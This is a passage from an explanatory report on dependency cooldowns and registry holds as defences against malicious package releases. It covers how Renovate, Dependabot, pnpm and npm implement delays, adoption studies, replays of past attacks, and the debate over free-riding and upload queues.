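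Some registries don't provide a publication time. Renovate gives GHCR and Quay, which store container images (programs packaged with the files they need to run), as examples. Since version 42, Renovate has treated an undated release as too young and held it back indefinitely, whereas earlier versions proposed it immediately. By default, pnpm skips the age check for a package if its registry gives no dates. Some private registries and mirrors omit dates, so a company could set a cooldown in pnpm and still install every new release immediately. pnpm also has an option to stop with an error instead.

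Whoever builds a container image can set the creation date inside it, so an attacker could backdate an image to get past the cooldown. Renovate therefore accepts only dates from the registry.

GitHub Actions are harder to date reliably because they come from Git repositories. Dependabot uses the date of the commit that a version tag points to, even if the release came out much later. A release published from a 100-day-old commit can therefore pass a seven-day cooldown on its first day. Renovate also uses the commit date when it reads tags. Since the person who makes a commit can set its date, an attacker may be able to make a new release look old.

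Moved tags can defeat a cooldown more directly. In the trivy-action attack, a cooldown might not have stopped Renovate from replacing safe commit hashes with malicious ones. According to Renovate, it may measure such an update's age from the version's original release, so the malicious code can pass immediately. On Docker Hub, another container image store, moving a tag updates its date and restarts the wait.

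A cooldown can delay a useful precaution in Renovate, which is replacing a movable tag with a fixed commit hash. Renovate first checks the age of the newest release that matches the tag. If new releases keep arriving before the cooldown ends, the check never passes and the project continues to use the movable tag. Renovate recommends a shorter wait for this kind of update, or none.

Smaller problems arise when a maintainer publishes several related packages one after another. Suppose a framework comes out at 10:00 and its matching plugin at 10:04. If a bot with a three-day cooldown checks at 10:02 three days later, the framework is old enough but the plugin isn't, so the bot may propose a combination that doesn't work. If the new framework requires the new plugin, pnpm in strict mode would stop with an error, while pnpm in loose mode would install the plugin before its cooldown ends. Renovate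 44.103.2 added a buffer for related packages that appear shortly after the main one.

### Who had chosen a cooldown by April 2026

Tanaka and colleagues studied how popular open-source projects used Dependabot's cooldown in its first ten months. They started with the 10,000 most-starred GitHub repositories and removed forks, archived projects and repositories whose details they couldn't retrieve. That left 9,165 repositories, of which 1,529 had a Dependabot configuration file. They then excluded inactive projects and unusable configurations, leaving 1,462. One excluded repository had written `default: 4` instead of `default-days: 4`, so its apparent four-day cooldown didn't delay any updates.

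By 30 April 2026, 135 of the 1,462 repositories (9.2%) had adopted a cooldown. The largest monthly increases were in March and April. The axios attack on 31 March may have encouraged some of the April adoptions, but it happened too late to explain most of the March increase. The trivy-action attack on 19 March may have contributed to that increase, although the study doesn't separate the effects of individual attacks.

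Two of the researchers read the commit messages, pull requests and linked discussions to find out why each project had added a cooldown. They identified a motive for 92 projects, of which 83 had security motives. For 43 of those 83, the immediate reason was a warning from a linter, a program that checks files for known mistakes. Another 32 had security motives unconnected with a linter, and the remaining 8 combined security with maintenance or gave stability as a vaguer reason. Six projects wanted the cooldown purely for maintenance, mainly to reduce the number of pull requests, and the other three had copied a shared configuration automatically.

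The motive was unknown for 43 of the 135 adopters. Even if none of those 43 had security in mind, 61.5% of all adopters did. Linters make this result harder to interpret, because a developer may add a cooldown to clear a warning without thinking much about attacks.

Linters may also have influenced the length that projects chose. The researchers counted each package ecosystem in a repository separately, so a project that used both npm and Docker could count twice. Cooldowns were active in 251 of these cases, and 244 of those set a general delay, ranging from 2 to 42 days. Seven days was the most common choice, used in 157 cases (64.3%). The widely used linter zizmor warns by default about any Dependabot cooldown shorter than seven days. Some projects probably chose seven days to satisfy it, so the popularity of that length is weak evidence that developers compared different lengths and found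 a week to be best.

Few projects used the more detailed controls. Separate delays for different parts of the version number appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and several projects later removed them. Five projects excluded specific packages from the delay, for reasons such as trusting packages from the same organisation or needing to update cryptographic code quickly. Projects that changed their general delay always lengthened it, from three or four days to seven.

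None of the 135 repositories had abandoned cooldowns by the end of the study, but a few had removed them temporarily because of technical problems. Three repositories belonging to Homebrew, a package manager for macOS and Linux, did so while their maintainers investigated why Dependabot had stopped opening pull requests. In two others, the cooldown setting stopped Dependabot from running because Dependabot didn't yet support cooldowns for Docker. Both restored the setting once support was added. A mistake of this kind could leave a project without any updates, so it is worth checking that the bot still runs after a configuration change.

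Projects that adopted a cooldown tended to be larger and busier. They had a median of 360 contributors, compared with 179 for the rest, and received 54 Dependabot pull requests during the study, compared with 19. They were also more likely to have a published security policy. Projects that used GitHub's automerge have the most to gain from a cooldown, but they were not clearly more likely to adopt one. About 20% of adopters used automerge, compared with 13.4% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The automerge figures leave out merges by third-party tools.

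The study covered only popular public repositories and only Dependabot cooldowns. Some of the 1,327 non-adopters may have had a cooldown in their package manager. The researchers also didn't measure whether the cooldowns had stopped any attacks. Their observations ended ten weeks before Dependabot's default changed. Until that change, projects that didn't set a cooldown had no wait. Non-adopters that still use Dependabot for version updates and haven't opted out now wait three days.

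## How many known attacks a cooldown would have stopped

A cooldown that works leaves no trace in the project it protects, so the attacks it stops are hard to count. Researchers have instead compared how long malicious releases from past attacks stayed online with the length of a cooldown. The results depend heavily on which attacks they include.

### A replay of 41 malicious releases

The most careful comparison is by Santos-Grueiro, which is also the source of the example fleet's removal times. It covers 12 incidents involving stolen credentials, ten on npm and two on PyPI, from the 2018 attack on the package eslint-scope to the 2026 attack on axios. Half of the attackers had the maintainer's registry account, and the rest had only a publishing token, a key that lets a program upload releases.

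Santos-Grueiro collected the incidents from public write-ups. An incident qualified if an advisory or postmortem listed the malicious versions and attributed them to stolen credentials. Campaigns that hit many packages, such as the Shai-Hulud worms, contributed only one or two each. This keeps a single worm from dominating the results, but 17 of the 41 releases still come from two attacks, nine from one on the packages coa and rc and eight from one on Nx, a build tool.

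The registries no longer serve these releases, so their removal times come from the write-ups. Seventeen of the times are exact. Another 20 are upper bounds, where a write-up shows, for example, that a release was gone by noon but not when it was removed. Three are inferred from other facts, and one is unknown. An upper bound can only understate how well a cooldown would have worked, because the release was removed at that time or earlier. The median of 3.1 hours may therefore be too long.

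A strict one-day cooldown would have let through five of the 41 releases. These were releases of eslint-config-prettier, a package of settings for checking code style, and @rspack/core, part of a tool that bundles code for the web. A seven-day cooldown would have blocked four of the five, and the fifth is the one with no known removal time. A three-day cooldown would have done as well on this list as a seven-day one, because no known removal took longer than 2.5 days.

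pnpm's optional check for missing records of origin would have refused all five releases that a one-day cooldown let through, so the two rules together would have stopped all 41. That result is fragile. Santos-Grueiro had to infer that those five releases lacked the records. The check flags 17 of the 41 releases in total, and the attackers had enough access to get 15 of the 17 past it by adding a record.

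### Beyond the publicised cases

The replay includes only attacks that somebody found and wrote up, so it probably over-represents popular packages. These have many users and security companies watching them, so their malicious releases are likely to be removed sooner than those of obscure packages. Undiscovered attacks affect the figures for recent years most. If a backdoor from the summer of 2026 is found in 2028, it will count against cooldowns then, but the current figures omit it.

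Santos-Grueiro addresses part of this problem with a census of npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026 in the GitHub Advisory Database, a public catalogue of vulnerable and malicious packages. To exclude packages that were malware from the start, the census includes only those with at least three apparently clean versions published 30 days or more before the attack. npm must also have taken down at least one malicious version. This leaves 4,229 malicious versions of 1,654 packages. The study uses the date of each advisory in place of removal times.

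| Time since publication | Replay: releases that a strict cooldown of this length keeps out (of 41) | Replay: incidents in which it keeps out every release (of 12) | Census: versions with an advisory by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36 | 10 | 76% |
| 7 days | 40 | 11 | 83% |
| 30 days | 40 | 11 | 90% |

Short cooldowns look less effective in the census. Only 76% of the malicious versions had an advisory within a day, and a tenth still had none after a month. Advisories often appear after npm has removed a release, so a one-day cooldown would probably have kept out more than 76% of the versions, but the data can't show how many more.

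The speed of advisories also varied between campaigns. Of the 507 versions in the census that pnpm's check would have flagged, only 45% had an advisory within a day and 48% within a week. Two outbreaks account for about 70% of these versions, so late advisories in one or two cases may explain much of the gap. Still, this variation is a reason not to treat any single percentage as the success rate of a cooldown.

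In a conference talk, Tassio (2026), a doctoral student at the University of Kansas, used the same database to look for a suitable cooldown length. He combined detection times with npm download figures to estimate when developers could be confident that a release contained no malicious code. He recommends eight days, and expects significant security benefits with little or no harm to developers. The replay gives no reason to prefer eight days to three, but the census gives some reason to wait longer than one. To Tassio's knowledge, nobody had previously based such a recommendation on evidence; if so, the makers of update tools chose their defaults without evidence for a particular length.

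### Two informal surveys and GitHub's three days

The idea had spread before either analysis appeared. In November 2025 William Woodruff, a co-author of Python's standard for signed release records, argued for what he called dependency cooldowns. In eight of the ten attacks he examined, the malicious code was available for less than a week, according to Nesbitt's *package managers need to cool down* (2026). Woodruff calculated that a 14-day cooldown would have stopped all but one. The exception must be the backdoor in the compression library xz, which went unnoticed for about five weeks.

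Woodruff described his sample as very small. According to Willison's *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (2025), Woodruff thought cooldowns would stop most highly visible attacks that affect many users, though some attackers would still get through. Highly visible attacks are also the most likely to enter a sample like his.

After the axios attack, the developer Dani Akash compiled a longer list in *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, covering 21 incidents that he thought developers were most likely to have heard of. He estimated that a seven-day cooldown would have blocked 11, shortened the exposure in 2 and made no difference to 8. The rows of his table add up to these totals. He says the list isn't a controlled study.

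Akash's total of 21 incidents is unfavourable to cooldowns because it includes five that did not involve a malicious release on a package registry: SolarWinds, 3CX, Codecov, Polyfill.io and Log4Shell. Without those five, cooldowns would have stopped 11 of 16. But at least two of the 11 are doubtful. In the attacks on trivy-action and tj-actions, another component for automated workflows, the attackers moved version tags, which can bring in malicious code without any update for a cooldown to delay.

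Some of his exposure times are also rough. He gives xz more than two years, which is how long the attacker spent gaining trust. He defines exposure as starting with the malicious publication, so the figure should be closer to Woodruff's five weeks. He gives the Nx attack about a day, but Datadog says the packages were live for around four hours. Neither correction changes the result for a seven-day cooldown.

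Woodruff's and Akash's results agree reasonably well with the replay, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the three lists of attacks overlap. All three include the attacks on Nx and on Ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition.

Akash's list matters more than most blog posts because GitHub almost certainly relied on it. To explain Dependabot's three-day default, GitHub cites a review of 21 widely reported supply chain incidents between 2018 and 2026, and Akash describes his survey in nearly the same words. GitHub also gives four examples of malicious releases that were gone within hours (axios, Solana web3.js, ua-parser-js and Ledger Connect Kit), and Akash's conclusion uses the same four. GitHub doesn't name the reviewer, so the match isn't certain, but two separate reviews are very unlikely to share the same number of incidents, dates and examples.

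If the review is Akash's, GitHub's main evidence for a three-day cooldown is one developer's informal list, which he used to test a seven-day cooldown. By his exposure times, eight of the 11 attacks he counts as blocked lasted clearly less than three days, including the trivy-action attack, in which tags were moved. The malicious torchtriton package, which affected users of the machine-learning library PyTorch, lasted about five days and would have got through. The other two cases are unclear, because tj-actions lasted about three days and he gives only "days" for the attack on Gluestack's React Native packages. These times still support GitHub's claim that a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived attacks, but they are little help in deciding whether three days is better than two or five.

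GitHub's own figures don't settle that either. GitHub published more than 6,500 npm malware advisories in its database in the year to May 2026, up from about 6,200 the year before, which shows that malware is common but not how quickly it was removed. Most of the advisories also seem to concern packages that no existing project would have been using, since Santos-Grueiro's census found attacks on only 1,654 established packages in about three and a half years. GitHub's remaining argument is that others had also chosen three days, so developers would see consistent behaviour as they moved between tools.

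The replay supports a three-day cooldown better than GitHub's own post does. All 40 malicious releases in the replay with a known removal time were removed within three days. The replay's data collection ran into the autumn after the default changed.

### Attacks that outlast the wait

The xz attacker spent about two years gaining the maintainer's trust before adding the backdoor. Somebody found it partly by luck, while investigating why a system was running more slowly than expected. The npm package event-stream carried malicious code for about two months in 2018. A cooldown long enough to stop that attack would also delay every ordinary release by about two months, which few projects would accept.

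In the SolarWinds and 3CX attacks, malware entered commercial software while the companies were building it. Customers received it in the vendor's product, so a cooldown in a package manager would not have protected them. Akash gives exposure times of about nine months for SolarWinds and several weeks for 3CX, so a delay on the vendor's updates would have needed to last at least that long.

If attackers compromise an open-source project's build system and publish a malicious release to a registry, a cooldown can still help, provided the registry removes the release before the cooldown ends. Cooldowns apply regardless of how a release was published. Santos-Grueiro found 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers had published through the projects' own automated publishing systems. The replay excludes such releases because it covers only stolen credentials. For Ultralytics, it counts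 two versions uploaded with a stolen token but omits two earlier ones published through the project's own workflow.

These categories overlap. Valsorda's *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* traces the theft of the Rspack maintainer's token to a flaw in another project's automated workflow. In the attack on Kong Ingress Controller, the attacker bypassed a workflow restriction by impersonating Dependabot.

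Sabotage by maintainers is harder to classify. Akash argues that no delay would have caught it because the maintainer is the trusted party, but in his table a cooldown reduces the exposure to colors and faker. The table seems closer to the truth, because a cooldown helps whenever somebody notices the damage and the bad release is removed before the wait ends, whoever published it. Sabotage that breaks every program using a package should be noticed quickly. The sabotage of node-ipc, whose maintainer added code that wiped files on Russian machines, affected a narrower group and remained a problem for weeks.

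Attackers can also plan around cooldowns. Datadog expects patient ones to write malware that stays idle until the wait is over. Such malware does nothing suspicious at installation, so it takes longer to discover, and scanners find it only if their rules cover the signs it leaves in the code. *on dependency cooldowns* (2025), a reply to Woodruff, argues that past attacks are poor evidence of what attackers would do if everybody waited a week, because past attackers expected their targets to update quickly. An attacker might even register a vulnerability in the package's previous version so that projects hurry to install the malicious release as an urgent fix.

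Woodruff's original argument contains a partial answer. Attackers often wait already, but they do so before publishing, and weeks or months can pass between their first access to a project and the malicious release. Once the release is public, somebody usually catches it within hours or days. A cooldown lengthens this public phase, when security companies can read the code, so even idle malware has to escape their notice. Adapting would therefore take attackers some effort. It might not be much for a skilled attacker, though, and cooldowns will probably do worse against future attackers than the replay suggests. The replay also assumes that people will still find malware promptly when most users are waiting, which is disputed.

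The reply to Woodruff argues for other defences instead, such as preventing a package from reading files or contacting servers during installation without the user's permission. Those restrictions could limit the damage from malware of any age. Projects can also combine them with a cooldown, which most could turn on today by editing one line of configuration.

### Faults that come to light only in use

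These surveys barely cover ordinary mistakes. Akash's one example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a Java logging library. The flaw had existed since 2013 but wasn't widely known until December 2021, so no practical cooldown would have helped. GitHub still says that Dependabot's default cooldown gives people time to catch broken releases as well as compromised ones.

That is plausible for faults that many users hit at once, such as the crashes that followed the faulty is-promise release. Other faults appear only with unusual data, under heavy load or in combination with another package. Finding them takes people who use the release in varied ways, and how many people do so may matter more than how long the cooldown lasts. Scanners and researchers, however, can sometimes recognise malware without running the program for its intended purpose.

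Registries remove malware, but a maintainer who makes a mistake may publish a repaired version and leave the faulty one available. A cooldown then delays both versions equally. Suppose that, in the example fleet, the repair comes three hours after the faulty release. Without a cooldown, the 125 repositories that check in those three hours take the faulty version. With a three-day cooldown, the faulty version becomes old enough at hour 72 and the repair at hour 75, so 125 repositories still take the faulty version because they check between those hours.

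The cooldown only delays the faulty release by three days. Developers can use that time to read the bug reports and block the version by hand, but a fleet that merges automatically may have nobody doing that. Without a manual block, the release stays out only if its maintainer withdraws it or the bot skips releases that have a newer fix waiting.

### One day or three in the example fleet

Bad releases A and B are malicious releases that the registry does withdraw, so the fleet's results depend on the difference between the removal time and the cooldown. If the registry withdraws a release after *r* hours and the cooldown lasts *d* hours, the number of repositories that adopt it is

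1,000 × (*r* − *d*)/24,

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1,000. Every repository obeys the cooldown in this calculation.

| Cooldown | Adopt A (withdrawn after 3 hours) | Adopt B (withdrawn after 60 hours) | Urgent fix arrives, without a bypass | Average wait for the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 1,000 | 0 to 24 hours | 12 hours |
| 1 day | 0 | 1,000 | 24 to 48 hours | 36 hours |
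| 2 days | 0 | 500 | 48 to 72 hours | 60 hours |
| 3 days | 0 | 0 | 72 to 96 hours | 84 hours |
| 7 days | 0 | 0 | 168 to 192 hours | 180 hours |

One day stops A but only postpones B, while a two-day cooldown protects the half of the fleet whose checks fall after B's withdrawal.

Lengthening the cooldown from three days to seven makes no difference to A or B, but it delays the fix by four days. The extra days would matter for a slower attack like the one on torchtriton. A release that stayed online for five days would reach all 1,000 repositories under a three-day cooldown and none under a seven-day one. Santos-Grueiro's replay contains no release known to have lasted that long, but Akash's list does, and the census doesn't rule out others.

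A working security bypass would bring the average wait for the fix back to 12 hours, whatever the length of the cooldown.

### When a cooldown makes a worm die out

The fleet calculation counts only the repositories that a cooldown protects directly. When the malware is a worm, cooldowns also protect people who don't use them, because a maintainer who never installs the worm can't pass it on. Woodruff notes that several of the ten attacks he examined led to further attacks, which suggests that this effect could be large.

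An invented worm shows how it works. Suppose that each infected maintainer would, on average, infect three more. Suppose also that cooldowns cover 70% of the installs through which the worm would have spread, and that the registry removes every infected release before those cooldowns end. Only the remaining 30% of the installs can pass it on, so the average falls to

3 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.9.

Each round of infections is now smaller than the last. If ten maintainers are infected at the start, the next rounds have on average 9, then about 8, then about 7, and the worm infects about 100 people before it dies out. Without cooldowns, the rounds would be 30, 90 and 270, and the total would reach 400 after three rounds.

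An outbreak shrinks only when each infected maintainer infects fewer than one other on average. If that average would be *R* without cooldowns, and cooldowns cover a share *c* of the relevant installs, it falls to *R*(1 − *c*). For *R* = 3, cooldowns must cover more than two-thirds of those installs to bring the average below 1. At 60% coverage, the average is 1.2 and the worm keeps spreading, although more slowly. For *R* = 5, coverage must exceed 80%.

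Cooldowns alone can stop the worm only if the registry removes each infected release before the cooldown ends. If removal takes two days and the cooldowns last one day, the installs they cover still happen and the average can return to three. The worm does spread more slowly, which gives defenders more time.

How much cooldowns slow a worm of this kind also depends on who uses them. The worm needs a machine with publishing credentials to spread, so a cooldown at a company that publishes nothing protects the company without slowing the worm. If maintainers of popular packages use cooldowns less than other developers do, or often override them, cooldowns could cover 70% of all installs and still leave each infected maintainer infecting well over one other on average. The calculation also treats all infected maintainers alike, although one with access to hundreds of packages could infect far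 more people than the average.

Both the 70% and the three are assumptions. Dependabot's new default has probably raised the share of installs that a cooldown covers, but it doesn't protect a maintainer who installs a package by hand. Datadog reported in February 2026 that half of the organisations it examined used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

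## Registry holds, phased adoption and the free-rider objection

The figures for cooldowns are based on the assumption that a bad release is found just as quickly when most users wait as when most install it at once. Cal Paterson, a developer, disputed this in April 2026 and argued that waiting is unfair to the people who install first. He wanted registries to hold back every release instead, so that nobody could install one early by accident. A proposal from May 2026 would leave the delay with each project but vary its length between projects.

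### The free-rider objection

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* (Paterson, 2026) argues that a cooldown works because people without one install the release first. Some of them get hacked, the registry withdraws the release, and those who waited never install it. Paterson calls the early installers "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers". In a later forum discussion, he said that commercial users bothered him most, such as a company that waits two weeks to install a new version of LiteLLM while hobbyists install it the same day.

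That complaint would stand even if cooldowns worked perfectly for their users. A separate objection is that cooldowns stop working once everybody uses them. Shibata, the maintainer of Ruby's package tools, called this the "guinea pig" problem in *Should RubyGems/Bundler Have a Cooldown Feature?* If nobody tries a release during the wait, nobody discovers its problems, and the wait achieves nothing.

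The example fleet shows how much depends on this. Suppose that its 1,000 repositories are the only users of the package, that all of them apply a three-day cooldown, and that nobody notices bad release A until three hours after the first repository installs it. The registry then withdraws the release at hour 75 instead of hour 3. By that time 125 repositories have adopted it, exactly as many as with no cooldown, and the fleet also gets its urgent fixes three days late. But if a scanner finds release A three hours after the upload, no repository adopts it. If scanners catch a share *s* of such releases during the wait and only victims reveal the rest, the average number of adopters is

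125 × (1 − *s*),

or 25 when scanners catch 80%.

Woodruff, who had popularised cooldowns, replied on the forum Lobsters, in a thread that carlana had opened about Paterson's essay. He accepted that cooldowns are a form of free-riding, and said that for mostly unpaid maintainers this is the goal. But in his view, cooldown users free-ride on security companies, not on other developers. These companies gain publicity by being first to report malware, so they have a reason to examine new releases whether or not anybody has installed them. Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* that Woodruff had earlier answered the same worry by saying that maintainers and registry operators also look for attacks, and that some people will always want the newest version.

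Others in the thread defended waiting because a cooldown lets each user decide how much risk to accept. Paterson answered that someone who ran `pip install litellm` at the wrong moment hadn't chosen anything, and he is surely right. But waiting also helps people who don't wait, to some extent. It slows worms and, as one commenter pointed out, makes an attack on everybody less profitable because fewer people install immediately.

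In the discussion of his May proposal, *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, quad doubted that security companies would keep scanning packages for malware. He argued that publicity rewards them for finding it in popular packages, which leaves out users of less popular ones. A supporter of cooldowns replied that new companies would replace any that stopped, because it costs little to start scanning and anyone can verify a finding. The broad census of npm attacks gives quad's worry some support, because advisories for its malicious versions came more slowly than removals in the well-publicised attacks, although the two measures aren't the same.

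### Victims found LiteLLM first

The accounts of the people who found the LiteLLM attack are evidence against Woodruff's claim that scanners detected it without needing any victims.

Attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.8 to PyPI at 10:52 on 24 March 2026, according to FutureSearch's timeline. Six minutes later, a plugin for the code editor Cursor installed it as a transitive dependency on a computer at FutureSearch. The malware was meant to run whenever Python started, but it also started another copy of Python, which ran the malware again, until about 11,000 processes had frozen the machine. FutureSearch describes this as a bug in the malware. The computer's user forced a restart at 11:09 and then investigated. The security advisory on Openwall (2026) credits Callum McMahon of FutureSearch as the reporter.

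A second victim wrote in Fibonar's Hacker News thread that he had found the malware at about the same time and in the same way. He thought it might have gone unnoticed for quite a bit longer without the bug.

According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), thirteen users reported LiteLLM, the first 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI quarantined the package, which stops downloads, after 2 hours 32 minutes. The bad versions had more than 119,000 downloads by then. PyPI estimated from the usual installation rate that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs were fetching whatever version was newest.

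The same campaign hit telnyx, another popular Python package. This time the warning came from PyPI's trusted reporters, whose reports carry extra weight and can trigger a quarantine automatically.

| Attack | Who raised the alarm | Time from release to detection |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Users, at least two of whose machines had frozen | First report after 1 hour 19 minutes |
| telnyx | PyPI's trusted reporters | First report after 1 hour 45 minutes |
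| Tensorlake | Security researchers | About 11 minutes |
| xz | A developer investigating a slow system | About five weeks |

The telnyx release stayed online for 3 hours 42 minutes, over an hour longer than LiteLLM. Specialists were therefore slower to catch telnyx than victims were to catch LiteLLM, though one pair of attacks is weak evidence. The package's legitimate maintainers did not raise the alarm in any of the four attacks.

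The LiteLLM incident still doesn't disprove Woodruff's claim that timely discovery didn't need victims. A scanner might have caught the release if the freezing computers hadn't exposed it first. FutureSearch found that the project's GitHub repository had no tag or release for version 1.82.8, and a program can check for such a mismatch without running the code. Paterson himself thinks that automated scanners have become good at comparing a built package with its source, and that giving them more time is one of the easiest improvements to make.

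Scanners find a lot of malware. Shibata credits one member of the RubyGems security team, Maciej Mensfeld, with reporting over 20,000 malicious packages across several registries. But PyPI notes that most malware arrives as new packages, often with names that imitate popular ones, so a total like that is weak evidence that scanners catch altered releases of established packages. A universal three-day wait would probably still stop most crude malware, but it would be less effective against an attack like the one on xz, which was discovered only because somebody was using the altered release.

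### Paterson's upload queue

Paterson's alternative is a registry hold, which he calls an upload queue. It would work as follows.

1. The maintainer uploads the release. The registry stores it but doesn't yet offer it to package managers.
2. The registry runs its own automated checks and gives outside scanning companies access. If a company finds something, the registry displays its name prominently, so the company still gets its publicity.
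3. The registry publishes a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the new built package with the previous one. Volunteers can deliberately install the queued release to test it.
4. The registry notifies all the package's maintainers that a release has entered the queue. If none of them made it, they can object.
5. When the wait ends without an objection, the registry distributes the release to everyone.
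6. A company in a hurry can pay for expedited review. The automated checks still run to the end, but a person examines the release so that the registry can shorten the rest of the wait.

The notice to maintainers may be the most valuable step. In most of these attacks, the maintainers did not authorise the release at all, so they could recognise the problem without knowing how to detect malware. A stolen publishing token would be much less useful, because the attack would work only if every maintainer ignored the message for several days. The notice would not stop a maintainer who sabotages his own package, or the xz attacker, who had become a trusted maintainer.

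A queue also protects people who have never heard of cooldowns. A three-day registry hold would protect even the 100 repositories in the earlier example whose developers updated by hand, because they couldn't install the release until the hold ended. Python's many package managers also wouldn't each need their own cooldown feature.

Paterson doesn't think money is a serious obstacle. Debian has run its system for decades, npm belongs to Microsoft, and the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, has corporate sponsors who would benefit. Fees for expedited review could pay for a security team that also serves everyone else.

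### Debian's wait and gem.coop's second address

Paterson cites as a precedent Debian's wait between unstable and testing, which lasts 10, 5 or 2 days depending on the upload's urgency. The package must also build on every type of computer it built on before, introduce no new serious bugs and break no other packages in testing.

A program called britney applies these rules repeatedly during the wait. Debian's *A short introduction to migrations* gives the example of a package that has no blocking bugs until somebody files one against the new version. On its next run, britney blocks the package from moving. If the version already in testing turns out to have the same bug, the new version can move after all, because it would not make testing worse. The people who run britney can also override its checks by hand.

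Debian's wait is only loosely comparable to an upload queue, because anyone who runs unstable can install a new upload straight away, and Debian relies on those people to find bugs during the wait. They have volunteered, so Paterson's complaint about fairness doesn't apply to them. But if they all moved to testing, Debian would also be left without early users to find those bugs.

An attacker who gained upload rights could also choose a high urgency and get the two-day wait. However, in a Debian mailing list discussion, Paul Wise explained that the default urgency gave a five-day wait, and Julien (2014) pointed out that packages not yet in testing couldn't use a shorter one. Debian warns that its security team doesn't manage security updates for testing, so urgent fixes get less help than Paterson implies when he writes that the team expedites exceptions.

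Woodruff thinks the larger difference is who can upload. Debian accepts packages from a limited group of trusted people, whereas anyone can publish on PyPI. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects every day, and far more people hold PyPI credentials that an attacker could steal.

gem.coop (2026), a community-run server for Ruby packages, found a way to offer a delay without imposing one. Since January 2026 it has had a second address that hides any release less than 48 hours old and updates at least hourly. A project opts in by changing one line of its configuration, and any version of Bundler can use the address because the server does the filtering. When an urgent fix comes out, a developer can take that one package from the main address.

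This is in effect a cooldown run by a server. The malicious release is still available from the main address, so other people can install it first, and Paterson's complaint fully applies. gem.coop responds to the guinea pig problem as Woodruff does, by arguing that security companies will scan the newest releases even if no developer installs them. The service has since extended the delay to the namespaces where its users publish their own packages, but it is keeping the feature on its beta site until it resolves the reported problems.

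### Why registries have been reluctant

Brockmeier wrote in April 2026 that PyPI and similar registries had announced no plans for upload queues. Woodruff agreed with Paterson that a queue is "more correct" than a cooldown, but in his experience the people who run registries are hard to persuade, because a queue makes more work for them. Somebody has to write the code, agree on rules with the makers of package managers, and decide which releases may skip the wait.

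The last of these tasks also gives the registry a new responsibility, because it would decide on exceptions for every user of every package, whereas a cooldown leaves that decision to each project. Users could blame the registry for delaying a fix or for releasing malware early. Another participant in the Lobsters thread foresaw trouble over access to the queue. If anybody who claims to be a researcher can see the waiting releases, impatient users will get them that way. If the registry vets researchers, it will have to deal with leaks and complaints that it favours a few companies.

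Urgent fixes are the hardest problem. Some of Brockmeier's readers argued that a thief with a maintainer's credentials could use any shortcut meant for the maintainer. One suggested allowing the shortcut only if the upload cites a CVE, an entry in the public list of known vulnerabilities. Another replied that anyone can get a CVE issued. The first reader agreed but thought an attacker would hesitate to draw that much attention to a malicious upload, which is plausible but far from certain.

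Paterson's public diff could put users at greater risk when a security fix doesn't get the shortcut. The diff would show attackers what the maintainer had repaired, perhaps days before any user could install the repair. Another reader noted that language models have made it easy to work out an attack from such a change. A registry could hide the diff for security releases, but then fewer people would check the releases that skip most of the wait.

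A registry hold would slow even ordinary development. A reader who maintains small libraries described adding a feature to one and immediately using it in another project. In a chain of four dependent packages, if each can be released only after the previous one is installable, a 48-hour hold delays the last by eight days. One proposed remedy was to let people install a queued release by requesting its exact version. That would help the maintainer, but update bots often write exact versions too, so the registry would need a way to tell deliberate requests from automatic ones.

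In March 2026 Shibata wrote that RubyGems' maintainers were considering a narrower hold, which would delay only high-risk releases, such as those that follow a recent change of ownership. They were also considering publishing whether each release had passed a scan. In June they released Bundler's opt-in cooldown and checks on each package's contents at upload. RubyGems' *Cool down before you install* (2026) describes no delay at the registry. PyPI's advice after the LiteLLM attack likewise put the delay on the user's machine.

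### What npm has built

npm has introduced two measures that resemble a registry hold, but neither makes every release wait.

Staged publishing on npm has been generally available since May 2026. A project's automated build uploads the finished package to a queue, where nobody can install it. A maintainer then reviews the queue on the website or the command line and approves the release with a second factor, a proof of identity beyond the password. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* explains that approval makes the release installable. There is no minimum wait, so an available maintainer can publish an urgent fix within minutes, but there is also no guarantee that a scanner has checked the release first.

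Projects have to opt in to the queue. It is most useful when combined with trusted publishing, which lets a particular automated workflow upload to npm without a stored password or token. The project can restrict that workflow to staging, and npm will then reject any attempt to publish directly.

An attacker can also publish with a stolen token, because some npm tokens let programs such as automated builds publish without a second factor. GitHub planned to stop these tokens from changing account settings in early August 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a further step will stop them from publishing directly and allow them only to stage a release for a person to approve.

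That change would break the cycle that worms like Shai-Hulud depend on. The worm could still steal a token and stage an infected release, but the release would not be published until a maintainer approved it. *Shai Hulud Is A Choice (this is about npm and Microsoft)*, a blog.izs.me post by someone with experience running the npm registry, lists staged publishing first among measures that could help prevent the worm. In six of the 12 incidents that Santos-Grueiro replayed, the attackers had only a publishing token. Staging would have blocked those six if the tokens had been unable to publish any other way and no maintainer had approved the staged release.

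Approval helps less when attackers corrupt a release that the maintainer is expecting. If they get into the automated build, the staged package has the right name and version number and arrives at the right time. The maintainer may well approve it without reading the contents, much as developers merged the axios update from their bots. An attacker who has taken over the whole account, including its second factor, can approve the release without the maintainer.

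npm's other measure deals with some of those account takeovers. In June 2026 it began to put accounts responsible for the most widely used packages into a read-only state for 72 hours whenever they changed their email address or used a recovery code, the backup for a lost second factor. According to GitHub's *npm adds preventive account protection for high-impact accounts* (2026), attackers had been taking over accounts, changing the email address, creating new tokens and publishing malware. npm now sends an alert to the old address, so the real owner has three days to respond.

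In September npm extended part of this to all accounts. GitHub's *npm extends recovery-code security holds to all accounts* describes a 72-hour pause on publishing and creating tokens after any user signs in with a recovery code. The announcement doesn't extend the rule about email changes, so it apparently still covers only high-impact accounts.

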